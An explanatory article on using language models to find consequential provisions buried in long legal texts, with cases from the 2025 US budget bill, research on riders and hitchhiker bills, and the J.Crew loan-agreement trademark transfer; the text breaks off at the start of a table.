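# Can language models help overseers find consequential provisions buried in long legal texts?

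## Finding a buried provision: the task and how success is measured

Legal texts that bind many people are often too long for those people or their representatives to read. An overseer is anyone who must check such a text before or after it takes effect, such as a legislator, aide, auditor, journalist, judge or party to a contract. Overseers may have only a few days or hours to check a thousand pages, which may contain a provision with large effects. A provision is a unit of legal text that creates, changes or removes a right, duty, power or payment; in a contract, lawyers call it a clause. Large language models, the software behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can process a thousand pages in minutes, and public agencies and researchers have begun to try them on this work.

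Part of the length comes from omnibus bills, which combine many measures, often on unrelated subjects, for a single vote. The US Congress funds federal agencies each year through a dozen regular spending bills, and it now passes almost all of them inside omnibus measures. Of the 149 that became law for fiscal years 2012 to 2024, 147 did so this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* (2024). The Senate had passed only 17 of those 147 separately beforehand. Eleven of the 18 omnibus measures also contained legislation unrelated to that year's spending. Other large bills can also include provisions on very different subjects, such as one on state AI laws in the 2025 US budget bill.

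A rider is a provision added to a bill whose main subject is something else. The U.S. Senate's glossary also uses the word for an amendment to a spending bill that changes the permanent law behind a program. Sponsors like to attach riders to bills that must pass, since the rider might fail on its own (USAFacts, *Legislative rider definition*). The Texas Constitution limits most bills to one subject, partly to keep unrelated provisions from slipping in without proper vetting. An omnibus bill is still lawful there if every provision relates to a single subject, according to the Texas Legislative Council's *Reading Statutes and Bills*. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) describes amendments in Greece that are frequently placed in unrelated omnibus bills.

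### From the text to someone who can act

Suppose a long bill contains this line, invented for illustration: "In section 14(c) of the Rural Drilling Act, strike ', or controls the holder of,'." It looks like a minor wording fix. Section 14(c) currently reads: "A company that holds, or controls the holder of, a drilling permit shall pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill." After the amendment, only the company that holds the permit would have to pay.

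Catching a buried provision takes four steps. Someone must locate the text, work out its legal effect when read with the law or clauses it refers to, judge whether that effect is consequential, and get the finding to a person who can act on it in time.

The line is hard to find because it doesn't contain the words an overseer would search for, such as "spill" or "cost". Its legal effect also depends on other sections of the same Act, which the bill doesn't reproduce. If section 5 lets any registered company hold a permit, however small its assets, a drilling group can put each permit in an empty subsidiary and leave the public to pay for the leaks. If section 2 instead defines "holds" to include holding through a subsidiary, the deleted phrase was redundant and removing it changes nothing.

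Drafting rules offer some protection. Texas forbids "blind" amendments, and the Texas Legislative Council gives an example much like the invented one, a bill section that only deletes the phrase "in accordance with the rules of the State Board of Education." A Texas bill must quote at least the whole sentence it changes, with deletions struck through and additions underlined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Bills Amend Statutes* (2008), a US congressional committee that reports a bill must supply a comparative print showing how the bill would change existing law. The two rules that require this apply when a committee reports a bill, so they do not cover text added later.

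Some changes to the law don't look like amendments. A new provision can override an old one without naming it, and the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" leaves open which provisions it displaces; the Congressional Research Service warns of unforeseen consequences. Text added to an existing statute is subject to that statute's definitions, enforcement rules and general provisions. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) explains that inside the quotation marks of an amendment, "this Act" and "section 5" refer to the existing statute, not to the bill. In Greece, where Antonakaki and Ioannidis mapped 24,360 citations among 3,964 laws, understanding one provision often means reading several laws side by side. Even then the meaning may not be settled, since the drafter, the agency and the court can each interpret the same words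 differently, as the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* (2020) notes about federal bills.

Whether an effect is consequential depends on who is judging. The drilling amendment could ruin a rural county and pass unnoticed in a city without wells. People disagree even over simpler questions of relevance. In document review, if one assessor's choices serve as the answer key, a second assessor typically finds about 65% of them, and about 65% of the second assessor's own picks are in the key. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites that figure and also shows that an expert can reverse many of his own decisions. A Virginia state archivist who had sorted 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration re-sorted 2,798 of them without seeing his earlier decisions, and changed his mind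 on 901. The sample was stratified, so that rate does not carry over to the whole collection.

The overseer also has to find the provision in time. A federal bill takes effect on the day of enactment unless it sets another date. An overseer who learns of the drilling amendment the day before the vote can ask for its removal, but the day after, Congress has to pass another law to undo it.

### What a model does with a long document

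A model can draw on only so much text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages or more, so a window of a million tokens, now common among leading models, holds roughly 2,500 pages. A thousand-page bill fits, but the statutes it amends are not included unless someone supplies them, and they may be far longer.

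A model may also miss a provision even when the text fits in its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, measured this decline in 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. When they extended the range from 128,000 tokens to a million, the average overall score fell by 24.3%. The steadiest model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 8.5%. Retrieval and question answering, the abilities most needed to search for provisions, declined most. On retrieval, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 85 to 50 points out of 100.

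Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini, but accuracy depends heavily on what the model has to find. The ATLAS test plants eight similar passages in a text and asks the model for a particular one. This is a better match for searching a bill full of near-identical amending lines than looking for a single odd sentence. Stronger models have come out since, and their accuracy may fall less as texts get longer.

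The main alternative is to show the model only part of the document. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software splits the document into passages, selects those that best match a question, and passes only these to the model. *RAGSmith* (2025) reports that models allowed to read the full source can do better on some tests, but that RAG costs much less and can come close if the system reads the full source when a question requires it. Cruder tools cut off whatever does not fit, as happened to long contracts in a 2025 review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

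Splitting legal text is risky because many passages make sense only beside another. Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, give the example of a rule that the police shall recover their costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Paragraph 4(1) concerns officers who fail to complete training through their own fault. The police rule therefore answers the question of who gets the money back when an officer drops out through his own fault, but nothing in its wording matches that question. Jalocha and Michelsen built a set of such questions from Danish and Polish legal documents and had a language model write a short note of context for each passage before the search. The best system still placed the right passage among its top ten for only 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. They had removed questions that a plain search could answer, so the figures describe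 hard cases like the invented drilling amendment.

Errors can also arise before a model is given the bill, when software converts the printed document into structured text. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026), a test of such conversion, observes that the errors that matter tend to be small, such as a renumbered section, a citation matched to the wrong statute, or a struck word left standing. Texas bills strike through the words they delete from current law, so if the conversion loses the strike-through on a phrase, the phrase appears to remain in the law.

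### Targeted search and open-ended review

An overseer can ask a tool to do a targeted search or an open-ended review. Targeted search means looking for every provision of a kind described in advance, such as every clause that caps liability or every section that changes who pays for a spill. The description can be as crude as the keyword list in LegBranch's *How to spot policy riders in appropriations bills*, which begins with "notwithstanding", or it can be a paragraph of legal criteria that a model applies to each section in turn. Open-ended review means asking which provisions in a text matter, without specifying what to look for.

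In a targeted search, the person who wrote the description has already decided much of what counts as consequential. This also makes the results possible to check, because experts can mark every provision that fits the description in a sample of the text and compare their marks with the tool's. Open-ended review may have no agreed set of right answers to compare with. But a targeted search will miss whatever nobody thought to describe. For example, an overseer worried about spills might never have thought to ask about phrases that define who controls a permit holder.

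### Precision, recall and an evening's reading

Searches are judged mainly by recall, the share of the relevant provisions that the tool finds, and precision, the share of the provisions it flags that are relevant. In an exercise in the University of Mannheim's *Evaluation in IR* (2020), a collection holds four relevant documents and a system returns six, two of them relevant. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/6, or 33%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.4. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a tool cannot get a good F1 score by flagging everything.

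Accuracy, the share of all provisions that a tool sorts correctly, is a nearly useless measure when consequential provisions are rare. If 10 of a bill's 1,000 provisions are consequential, a tool that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

In a text of 1,000 provisions, 10 of them consequential, a tool with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of the other provisions would find 9 of the 10 and also flag about 50 of the other 990. Only 9 of its roughly 59 flags would be correct, a precision of about 15%. Precision is low because consequential provisions are rare. If *b* is the share of provisions that are consequential, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of wrong flags, precision equals *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is 1%, even a small *f* produces more wrong flags than correct ones. The table also gives the time needed to check every flag, assuming ten minutes each, which is a low estimate if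 the overseer has to look up the amended statute.

| Other provisions wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision | F1 | Time to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 0.26 | nearly 10 hours |
| 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% | 0.62 | just over 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1 | 90% | 0.90 | under 2 hours |

Reading all 1,000 provisions at the same pace would take 167 hours, so even the worst of these tools removes 94% of the work. That is enough help for an auditor with two weeks, but not for a legislative aide with four hours on the evening before a vote. She can check 24 flags, and if they come in no particular order, she should expect to reach fewer than four of the nine real ones. Cutting wrong flags from 5% to 1% would let her finish the list with time to spare. Putting the real provisions near the top of the list would help her almost as much, but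 it would not change precision, recall or F1, because none of them depends on the order of the flags.

The reverse failure, a short, mostly accurate list with gaps, is harder to notice because checking the items on the list doesn't reveal what is missing. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) tested eight leading models on financial texts in English, French and Greek. The models recognized individual facts correctly 97 to 99% of the time. When they were asked for all the evidence, their precision was 88.5 to 100% in each language, but their recall ranged from 51.6 to 83.5%. People are also bad at sensing this kind of gap. Cormack and Grossman describe an older experiment in which searchers stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found only 20%.

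The result also depends on the aide's own judgment. Cormack and Grossman distinguish a system's recall, which counts a document as found once it appears in front of the user, from end-to-end recall, which counts it only if the user also recognizes it as relevant. If the tool flags nine of the ten real provisions and she mistakes a third of them for harmless tidying, she finds only six. She could look for the tenth by reading unflagged provisions at random, but with the 5% tool there are about 940 of them. Checking 20 would take more than three hours and would find it about one time in fifty.

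## The 2025 US budget bill and the practice of adding unrelated provisions

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 1,037-page tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214. Within two weeks, two Republicans who had voted for it said they had not known about provisions they opposed. Mike Flood of Nebraska told a town hall that he had not known about a limit on judges' power to hold people in contempt for disobeying court orders. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote on June 3 that she had not known about a section barring states from regulating artificial intelligence for ten years. The Washington Examiner (2025) reprinted her post, which places the section on pages 278 and 279.

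Both said they would have voted no, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). A single defection would have defeated the bill, so either of them could probably have made the leadership remove a provision. Greene blamed the bill's length and the changes made up to the last minute, but the dates only partly support her explanation.

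### Eight hours for the final text, weeks for the two provisions

Members got the final text very late. The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, met just after 1 a.m. on May 21 without the manager's amendment, which contained the changes that Speaker Mike Johnson had promised to Republican holdouts (NOTUS's *Rules Committee Stumbles Toward the Finish Line*). Leaders released the amendment late that evening, States Newsroom reported. It moved up the start of work requirements in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and dropped a plan to sell public land. The bill reached the floor at 10:40 p.m., according to The New York Times, about eight hours before the vote. A member who spent all that time reading would have had 28 seconds a page.

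The two provisions had been public for much longer. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the AI clause on Sunday, May 11. It was subsection (c) of a section headed "Artificial intelligence and information technology modernization initiative", and the rest of the section concerned the federal government's use of commercial AI. At the committee's session that week, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called the clause a "shocking surprise addition" and read out letters against it from groups such as Consumer Reports. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, moved to remove it. The committee rejected his motion and approved its part of the bill by 29 votes to 24, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium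 on State AI Laws* (2025).

Warnings also came from outside Congress, and from both parties. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that 40 state attorneys general urged Congress on May 16 to drop the clause. They included Republicans from at least five states, among them Ohio and Utah. The Washington Times (2025), a conservative newspaper, covered the dispute the day before the vote. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to strike the clause in the Rules Committee, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, then raised it in the floor debate.

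The contempt provision had left its committee three weeks before the House passed the bill. On May 20, 2025, 21 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Johnson and asked him to strike it, citing it as section 70302. *A Terrible Idea*, an article on the law and national security website Just Security, had also described the provision's likely effect before the House voted.

The wording of both provisions changed between committee and floor. IAPP reported that the House version of the AI clause covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems "entered into interstate commerce", and that it now exempted laws carrying criminal penalties. The committee's contempt provision had said that no court may "use appropriated funds" to enforce certain contempt citations. A later amendment deleted those words, turning a limit on spending into a flat ban, according to the Congressional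 Research Service's *H.R. 1 Limitation on Enforcement of Contempt Orders* (2025). Fawbush, an editor at the legal site FindLaw, still quoted the old wording when writing after the vote about the provision the House had passed. Still, a member who had read either provision in mid-May would have understood it well enough to object. Comparisons between versions were also available. When the Budget Committee merged the committees' texts into one bill on the night of May 18, the law firm Manatt pointed its readers to a comparison of the merged text with each committee's version (Manatt's *House Budget Committee Makes Further Modifications to Reconciliation Legislation*).

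### Where the warnings stopped

More than a week before the vote, other people had found the AI clause, worked out its effect and judged that it mattered. Of the four steps, only getting the finding to members who could act on it remained. The clause names its subject, and readers can see roughly what it does without consulting another statute. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted about 450 words in the section. The clause's importance was also easy to establish, since 28 states and the Virgin Islands adopted or enacted at least 75 AI measures in 2025.

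The legal effect of the contempt provision was harder to work out. In the version the House passed, no federal court may enforce a contempt citation for disobeying an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, if "no security was given" under Rule 65(c) when the court issued it. The bill does not explain Rule 65(c), which requires a party seeking a temporary order to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. Just Security explained that judges rarely require this money from people who sue the government over unconstitutional acts, because most could not pay and so could not get the order. A reader who knew the rule but not this practice would see a technical condition and miss that the provision could make hundreds of existing orders unenforceable, on matters from antitrust to school desegregation.

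Even then, the provision's reach was still unclear. The Congressional Research Service published its analysis on June 12, three weeks after the vote, and listed six legal considerations. Courts don't generally require security for permanent injunctions, so a broad reading would have made many of those unenforceable too, while a narrow reading would not have affected them. The provision was not limited to orders against the government and seemed to cover orders that bind private companies. For new orders, a judge could avoid its effect by setting security at one dollar. For old orders, the winning party could go back to court and ask for a modified injunction, but this would cause delay. A tool that found section 70302 and summarized it in one confident sentence would have left out most of these details.

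So readers did find the provisions, and they understood the contempt provision well enough to act on it. Their warnings reached the Speaker, the committees, the press and the House floor, but Greene and Flood say the warnings did not reach them. Greene attributed her vote to trust in her Republican colleagues, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. Legislators commonly cope with a thousand pages this way, but it failed on this bill because the colleagues she relied on wanted the clause she had missed. Nearly everyone in Congress who warned about the provisions was a Democrat, and by the final night, according to The New York Times, nearly every Republican was going to vote yes.

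If Flood did not already know about the contempt provision, he learned of it from a voter. 3 News Now reported that the first question at his town hall came from a constituent who objected that the provision had no place in a budget bill.

The only evidence that the two members did not know about the provisions is their own word. The New York Times calls the size of a bill a "politically expedient excuse" that House Republicans have often used for votes on large spending bills. Deadline Detroit's *Michigan GOP Congress Members Voted for Big Beautiful Bill* reports that none of the seven Michigan Republicans in the House replied when asked whether they had known of the contempt provision and whether they supported it. Nobody knows how many members voted without knowing about the provisions, or how many of those preferred not to know.

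A language model that flagged the AI clause on May 12 would have given Greene's office little information beyond what attorneys general and newspapers were saying by May 21. It could have helped by matching provisions to readers' concerns. Greene objected that the clause violated states' rights, and a standing search for every provision that overrides state law would have put pages 278 and 279 in front of her staff regardless of what Democrats were saying. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the same clause "a terrific policy" to a reporter from NOTUS, so a general ranking of the bill's provisions by importance would have served the two of them differently. Greene would also have had to trust the source of the search and want the answer.

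Such a case is also limited evidence about detection, since these two provisions are known only because someone found them. A bill this prominent draws hundreds of expert readers with strong reasons to look, but a provision that all of them missed would not appear in any account of the bill.

### How the Senate removed both provisions

The bill still had to pass the Senate, so lawmakers could still act on the warnings. On June 3, the day of Greene's post, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states wrote to oppose the AI clause, Tuquero reported. Greene promised to vote against the bill if it returned to the House with the clause. Republican senators were split. Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS that a patchwork of state rules "simply is not workable", while Josh Hawley of Missouri hoped to remove the clause. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the clause so that states would lose federal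 broadband money if they refused to comply. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause.

Senate Republicans replaced the House's contempt provision with text that would have stopped judges from issuing temporary orders against the federal government unless the plaintiffs put up security to cover the government's costs and damages. House opponents wrote again, this time to ask for the removal of the new text, section 203 of the Judiciary Committee's part of the bill (Members of Congress, 2025). It was dropped after the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, found in June that it broke the Byrd rule, which lets senators object to non-budgetary provisions in a budget reconciliation bill. Keeping it would have taken 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats, according to Roll Call's *Injunction, immigration provisions caught in ‘Byrd rule’ review* (2025).

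Neither provision became law, so by July the overseers who had found them in May had the result they wanted. That result depended on the Senate being free to amend the text and, for the contempt provision, on a rule that applies only to budget reconciliation bills. If the Senate had passed the House bill unchanged, Greene's vote would have helped the AI clause take effect.

### How many bills become law inside other bills

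The AI clause got unusual attention, but moving policy inside a larger bill is routine, and political scientists have measured the practice in several ways. A hitchhiker bill is one that becomes law as text inserted into another bill. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) counted hitchhikers over two decades with software that works like a plagiarism detector. It searched for bills whose complete text appeared in another bill that became law in the same Congress. The researchers write in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that about half of the bills that became law did so this way.

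Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp had earlier analyzed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in this way. The bill that became the Act, H.R. 3590, began as seven pages on mortgage assistance for service personnel and ended as about 900 pages on health care. The three researchers compared each section of the final law with each section of every bill that had failed in the same Congress, and found hundreds of matches. Many of the provisions originally came from Republicans, none of whom voted for the Act. One of these provisions, on nursing home transparency, followed years of bipartisan committee work.

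The one-half figure undercounts text reuse because it leaves out bills from earlier Congresses and bills that survived only in part. It is also too broad a measure of buried provisions, because a defense policy bill can absorb a dozen smaller defense bills, and each counts as a hitchhiker even though it is on topic. Each hitchhiker was first introduced as its own bill, with a number, a sponsor and sometimes a hearing, so an overseer who can match the text to that bill can look up who wanted it and when.

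Congress has practical reasons for adding unrelated provisions to bills. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and only about 300 become law. Bills that raise revenue must start in the House, so a senator's tax proposal can pass only inside a House bill. Members of the minority party and members without a leadership post benefit most. When Casas and colleagues counted hitchhikers as successes, twice as many members had at least one success. They also think hitchhikers are "probably" judged more on their merits than on their partisan implications because they are much less visible.

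### Private vetting of additions to spending bills

The fullest defense of the practice comes from people involved in the process. Reynolds and Hanson (2023), in *Just How Unorthodox?*, studied the non-spending measures that Congress attached to omnibus spending bills from 2007 to 2016. They identified 235 of these add-ons from tables of contents and legislative records, then used plagiarism-detection software to look for their origins in other bills from the same Congress. They checked a bill by hand if at least 20% of its words appeared in the omnibus in runs of six or more, or at least 15% if the bill had 75 or more matching words. They also interviewed ten people who decide, or used to decide, what to attach, most of them congressional staff.

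The interviewees described a lot of checking that the public doesn't see. Party leaders choose what goes into the package, but they rarely add a measure until the committee responsible for its subject has cleared it. The "Four Corners", the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber, must agree to the whole package. Committee staff said they check a measure's substance with the agency concerned, partly because they and their chair would be blamed for an embarrassing mistake. Many add-ons are small and solve a real problem. One public lands bill concerned Louisiana homeowners who lacked clear title to their houses because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. Another measure saved the health insurance of retired coal miners whose plan was failing.

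The data partly support this account. Of the add-ons, 94% matched at least one bill that a member had already introduced. The other 6%, about 14 provisions, first appeared in public in the omnibus or just before it. An overseer with only a few hours might well start with provisions like these, since nobody outside the negotiations has had a chance to read them.

Reynolds and Hanson scored how evenly each measure's co-sponsors were split between the parties, using 1 − 2 × |0.5 − *d*|, where *d* is the Democratic share. An even split scores 1, and a measure with co-sponsors from only one party scores 0. Add-ons averaged 0.32, equivalent to a split of 84 to 16, and all public laws averaged 0.38, equivalent to 81 to 19. About half of each group had at least one co-sponsor from the other party. Reynolds and Hanson conclude that add-ons are mostly bipartisan but more partisan than public laws as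 a whole. Add-ons also got less formal deliberation, such as hearings and committee votes, than the important laws of almost every Congress the study covered.

Their evidence on vetting has an obvious weakness because it comes from people describing their own work. Their count also leaves out riders, the additions that cause the most concern, and many of the "general provisions" in spending bills. They refer readers to work by J. A. MacDonald on limitation riders, which forbid an agency to spend money on a stated purpose. They show that Congress often examines whole bills with a sponsor and a constituency before attaching them to a package, but not that it examines a two-line spending ban.

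The safeguards they describe also depend on the minority party having a veto. A spending bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and so needs support from both parties. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and in 2025 Republicans wrote theirs alone. The AI clause went through more public process than most add-ons do, with a committee debate and a recorded vote, but no Democrat on the committee supported it. Anyone who looked for the clause could find it, but the leaders needed only their own members' votes, and those members were not looking.

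One interviewee, an aide to Senate leaders, said that members have to act early to get something into a package, and that the day before is too late. Removing a provision presumably requires acting early too.

### Kellogg's test of whether unrelated provisions follow lobbying

*Frankenstein's bills*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Kellogg, 2026), argues that there is a special link between unrelated additions and organized interests, which we wouldn't expect if the additions were mostly harmless problem-solving. In this account, voters notice a bill's title and main provisions and lobbyists read the rest, so a legislator can please both. Kellogg uses the AI clause as a current example. Casas and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that low visibility probably protects hitchhikers from partisan reflexes.

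To test the idea, Kellogg collected 1,084,532 sections from 567,067 laws of the United States, France and the European Union, and gave each section two scores. The first, relative section length, is 1 minus the section's share of the sentences in its bill. A section of 10 sentences in a bill of 10,000 scores 0.999. Nearly every section in a bill that long scores close to 1, so the measure does little to identify which sections a reader might miss.

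The second score, semantic divergence, measures how far the vocabulary of a section is from the vocabulary of the bill's title. The method, known as TF-IDF, turns each text into a list of word weights. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in that text and rare in the whole collection, so "drilling" counts for a lot and "the" for almost nothing. If **a** is the list for the section and **b** the list for the title, then

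divergence = 1 − (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|).

Two texts with no words in common score 1. Two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 0.

A longer section can score higher than a shorter one that is just as relevant to the title. Take a simplified case where every word is weighted equally and the title has three meaningful words, "rural drilling safety". A section with 12 different words, including two of those three, scores 1 − 2 ÷ (√3 × √12), or 0.67. A section with 48 different words, including the same two, scores 0.83. Titles are short and sections are often long, so most sections in Kellogg's data score close to 1.

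Kellogg checked the measure on four large laws that journalists had described as full of obscure provisions. In the Affordable Care Act, the core changes to existing health law scored between 0.898 and 0.951, while a tax on indoor tanning scored close to 1. In the 2017 tax law, the central tax cuts scored between 0.903 and 0.954, and a tax credit for American Samoa scored 1. The obscure provisions ranked higher, as they should, but the gap was small. The measure did less well on the 2025 budget bill, where the highest scores went to clauses on what documents people must supply when they claim compensation for radiation exposure. These clauses are off the subject of a tax bill, but nobody had called them alarming. The bill's final title was little help because it mentions only "reconciliation" and the number of a budget resolution, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, and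 almost nothing in the bill shares a word with it.

Kellogg then compared the scores with lobbying spending and public attention in each policy area, measuring attention with surveys that ask people to name the country's most important problem. The table shows how much a section's divergence rises when lobbying in its policy area is one standard deviation higher.

| Public attention to the issue | Rise in divergence with more lobbying | 95% confidence interval |
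|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.020 | 0.011 to 0.030 |
| Average | 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.023 |
| High | 0.005 | −0.007 to 0.016 |
| Very high (top 5%) | −0.003 | −0.016 to 0.010 |

More lobbying is associated with more divergent sections on issues that get low or average attention, but not on issues that get a lot of attention. The AI clause followed a similar pattern. IAPP reported that taxes and spending drew far more attention than the clause during the House vote, and the clause lost 99 to 1 once it had become news in its own right.

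The statistical result is weaker than it looks in the table. The effects are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and lobbying, attention and the other factors in the model explain less than 1% of the variation within each country. Only 62,497 sections, about 6% of the total, have lobbying data, and nearly all the usable variation over time comes from the United States. The lobbying models also could not include Kellogg's strongest predictor, divided government, in which different parties control the executive and the legislature. Divergence is about 0.11 higher under divided government, which fits the older idea that unrelated provisions are added to win enough votes for a majority. When Kellogg repeated the analysis for whole laws instead of sections, lobbying still predicted divergence, but public attention no longer made a difference. Divergence also rose slightly in election years, although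 he had expected closer scrutiny to reduce it.

Kellogg says the scores cannot reveal intent. A high score may mark a favor to a lobby, a bargain with a reluctant member or a technical clause with unusual words. An overseer could use the scores to sort the sections of a long bill with little effort so that the odd ones come first, at least where the title describes the contents. The scores would not help find the invented drilling amendment, because it concerns drilling permits and would fit naturally in a bill about drilling.

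Rules can reduce the number of unrelated provisions before anyone has to search for them. In France, the average divergence fell from about 0.93 in the late 1980s to about 0.83 a decade later, after the government set up a commission in 1989 to make legislation more coherent. The timing suggests the commission may have helped, though Kellogg also received the French texts in a different form from the others. After a bill passes, France's Constitutional Council can also strike out provisions that are not sufficiently linked to the bill as first introduced. On January 25, 2024, it removed 32 such provisions from a single immigration law.

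### Two cases from November 2025

Supporters of the AI clause tried again with the National Defense Authorization Act, which a committee aide had described to Reynolds and Hanson as arguably the last authorizing bill that Congress must pass every year. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress not to "inject an AI moratorium" into the act, as reported in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). By then the attorneys general knew what to look for and where it was likely to appear, so they could object before any final text existed. Congress passed the act in December without the moratorium.

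A different provision passed that same November in the bill that ended the autumn's government shutdown. The Senate had added a clause allowing senators to sue for at least $500,000 if investigators obtained their phone records without telling them. House members found the clause before they voted, and some Republicans objected. But any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown, so the House passed it unchanged. A week later, the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal the clause.

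## The J.Crew loan agreement: harm from clauses read together

The AI clause and the contempt provision were each in a single section, so a critic could cite the section and ask Congress to strike it. Some harmful effects instead come from several clauses working together. In December 2016 J.Crew, an American clothing retailer, combined several clauses of its loan agreement to move most of its US trademarks out of its lenders' reach. No single clause would have allowed this, and lawyers regard each of them as ordinary.

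### What the lenders could seize, and from whom

J.Crew had borrowed $1,567 million in 2014 from a group of lenders, mostly banks and investment funds. The lenders had two main protections. The first was collateral, property they could seize if J.Crew failed to repay, including its trademarks. A lender's legal claim on collateral is called a lien. The second protection was a set of covenants, promises about what J.Crew would and wouldn't do until it repaid. A covenant typically bans a broad class of actions and then lists exceptions. Lenders call an exception with a dollar limit a basket.

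These protections depend on which company in the group holds the property. Under the agreement, which J.Crew (2014) filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the "loan parties" are J.Crew, its holding company and the subsidiaries that guarantee the loan. They pledge their property and must obey the covenants. Some restricted subsidiaries, often foreign ones, don't guarantee the loan but must still obey the covenants. An unrestricted subsidiary neither pledges its property to these lenders nor has to obey the covenants, so it can borrow from someone else and pledge whatever it owns. J.Crew's board could declare a subsidiary unrestricted as long as J.Crew was not in default and the group's debt was no more than six times its annual earnings.

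### How the trademarks left

By mid-2017, a parent company of J.Crew had $566.5 million outstanding on notes due in 2019. King & Spalding's *How Did They Do It?* explains that J.Crew had little to offer the noteholders because nearly everything it owned already secured the term loan.

Section 7.02 of the agreement bans investments, with 21 exceptions, (a) to (u). The definition of "investment" includes a capital contribution to another company, so giving a trademark to a subsidiary counts as one. J.Crew relied on three of the exceptions. Clause (c)(iv) let loan parties invest up to $150 million in restricted subsidiaries that did not guarantee the loan, and clause (n) allowed up to $100 million of other investments of any kind. J.Crew added the two limits together and contributed a 72.04% interest in the trademarks, valued at $250 million, to J.Crew Cayman, a restricted subsidiary that was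 not a guarantor. At that price, the trademarks were worth about $347 million in total, so J.Crew presumably chose the percentage to fit the combined limit.

Clause (t), which had no limit of its own, then let J.Crew Cayman reinvest what it had received under the other two exceptions. J.Crew Cayman passed the trademarks to J.Crew Brand Holdings, an unrestricted subsidiary, according to Torys' *The J.Crew “trap door” and its implications* (2019). J.Crew Brand Holdings licensed them back to J.Crew for a fee.

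IHS Markit reported that some loan investors believed the covenant on disposing of property, section 7.05, should have prevented this. But section 7.05 allows any disposal that the investment rules permit, and its last sentence releases the lenders' lien on collateral when a permitted disposal transfers it to anyone other than a loan party. On that wording, the lenders lost their lien as soon as the trademarks reached J.Crew Cayman. The next transfer also took the trademarks outside the covenants.

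### The lawsuits

J.Crew heard rumors that the lenders would declare a default, so it sued their agent first and asked the court to declare the transfer permitted. The parties settled before the court decided. In June 2017 J.Crew (2017) announced a deal with creditors who held about 67% of the notes and about 28% of the term loan. Noteholders would swap their notes for shares and up to $250 million of new notes secured on the trademarks. J.Crew would buy back $150 million of the term loan. Amendments to the loan agreement would send the remaining 27.96% of the trademarks the same way and direct the agent to drop the case. Lenders who accepted got a higher interest rate and tighter covenants, and holders of 88% of the term loan took part, according to King & Spalding.

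Funds affiliated with Eaton Vance and Highland Capital held out and sued, arguing that the deal needed every lender's consent (ABI's *J. Crew Lenders File New Lawsuit Over Trademark Transfer*). In September 2017 the dissenting lenders complained of a "secret trapdoor" (Locke Lord, 2017). A New York appeals court ruled in April 2019 that a clause in the amended agreement barred all their claims except the claim that J.Crew had transferred all or substantially all of the collateral without unanimous approval (FindLaw's *Eaton Vance Management v. Wilmington Savings Fund Society*). The court did not decide whether the three exceptions allowed the transfer. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

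The word "proceeds" in clause (t) might have changed the outcome. The clause covers investments "financed with the proceeds" of an earlier investment, and Torys questions whether a trademark received as a gift from a parent counts as proceeds. Nobody litigated the point, so a reader who had found the whole route in 2014 could have warned the lenders that J.Crew might take it, but could not have said whether a court would allow it.

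### Seven harmless clauses

The table lists the pieces in page order, with the reason a careful reader might pass each one.

| Page | Provision | Effect | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
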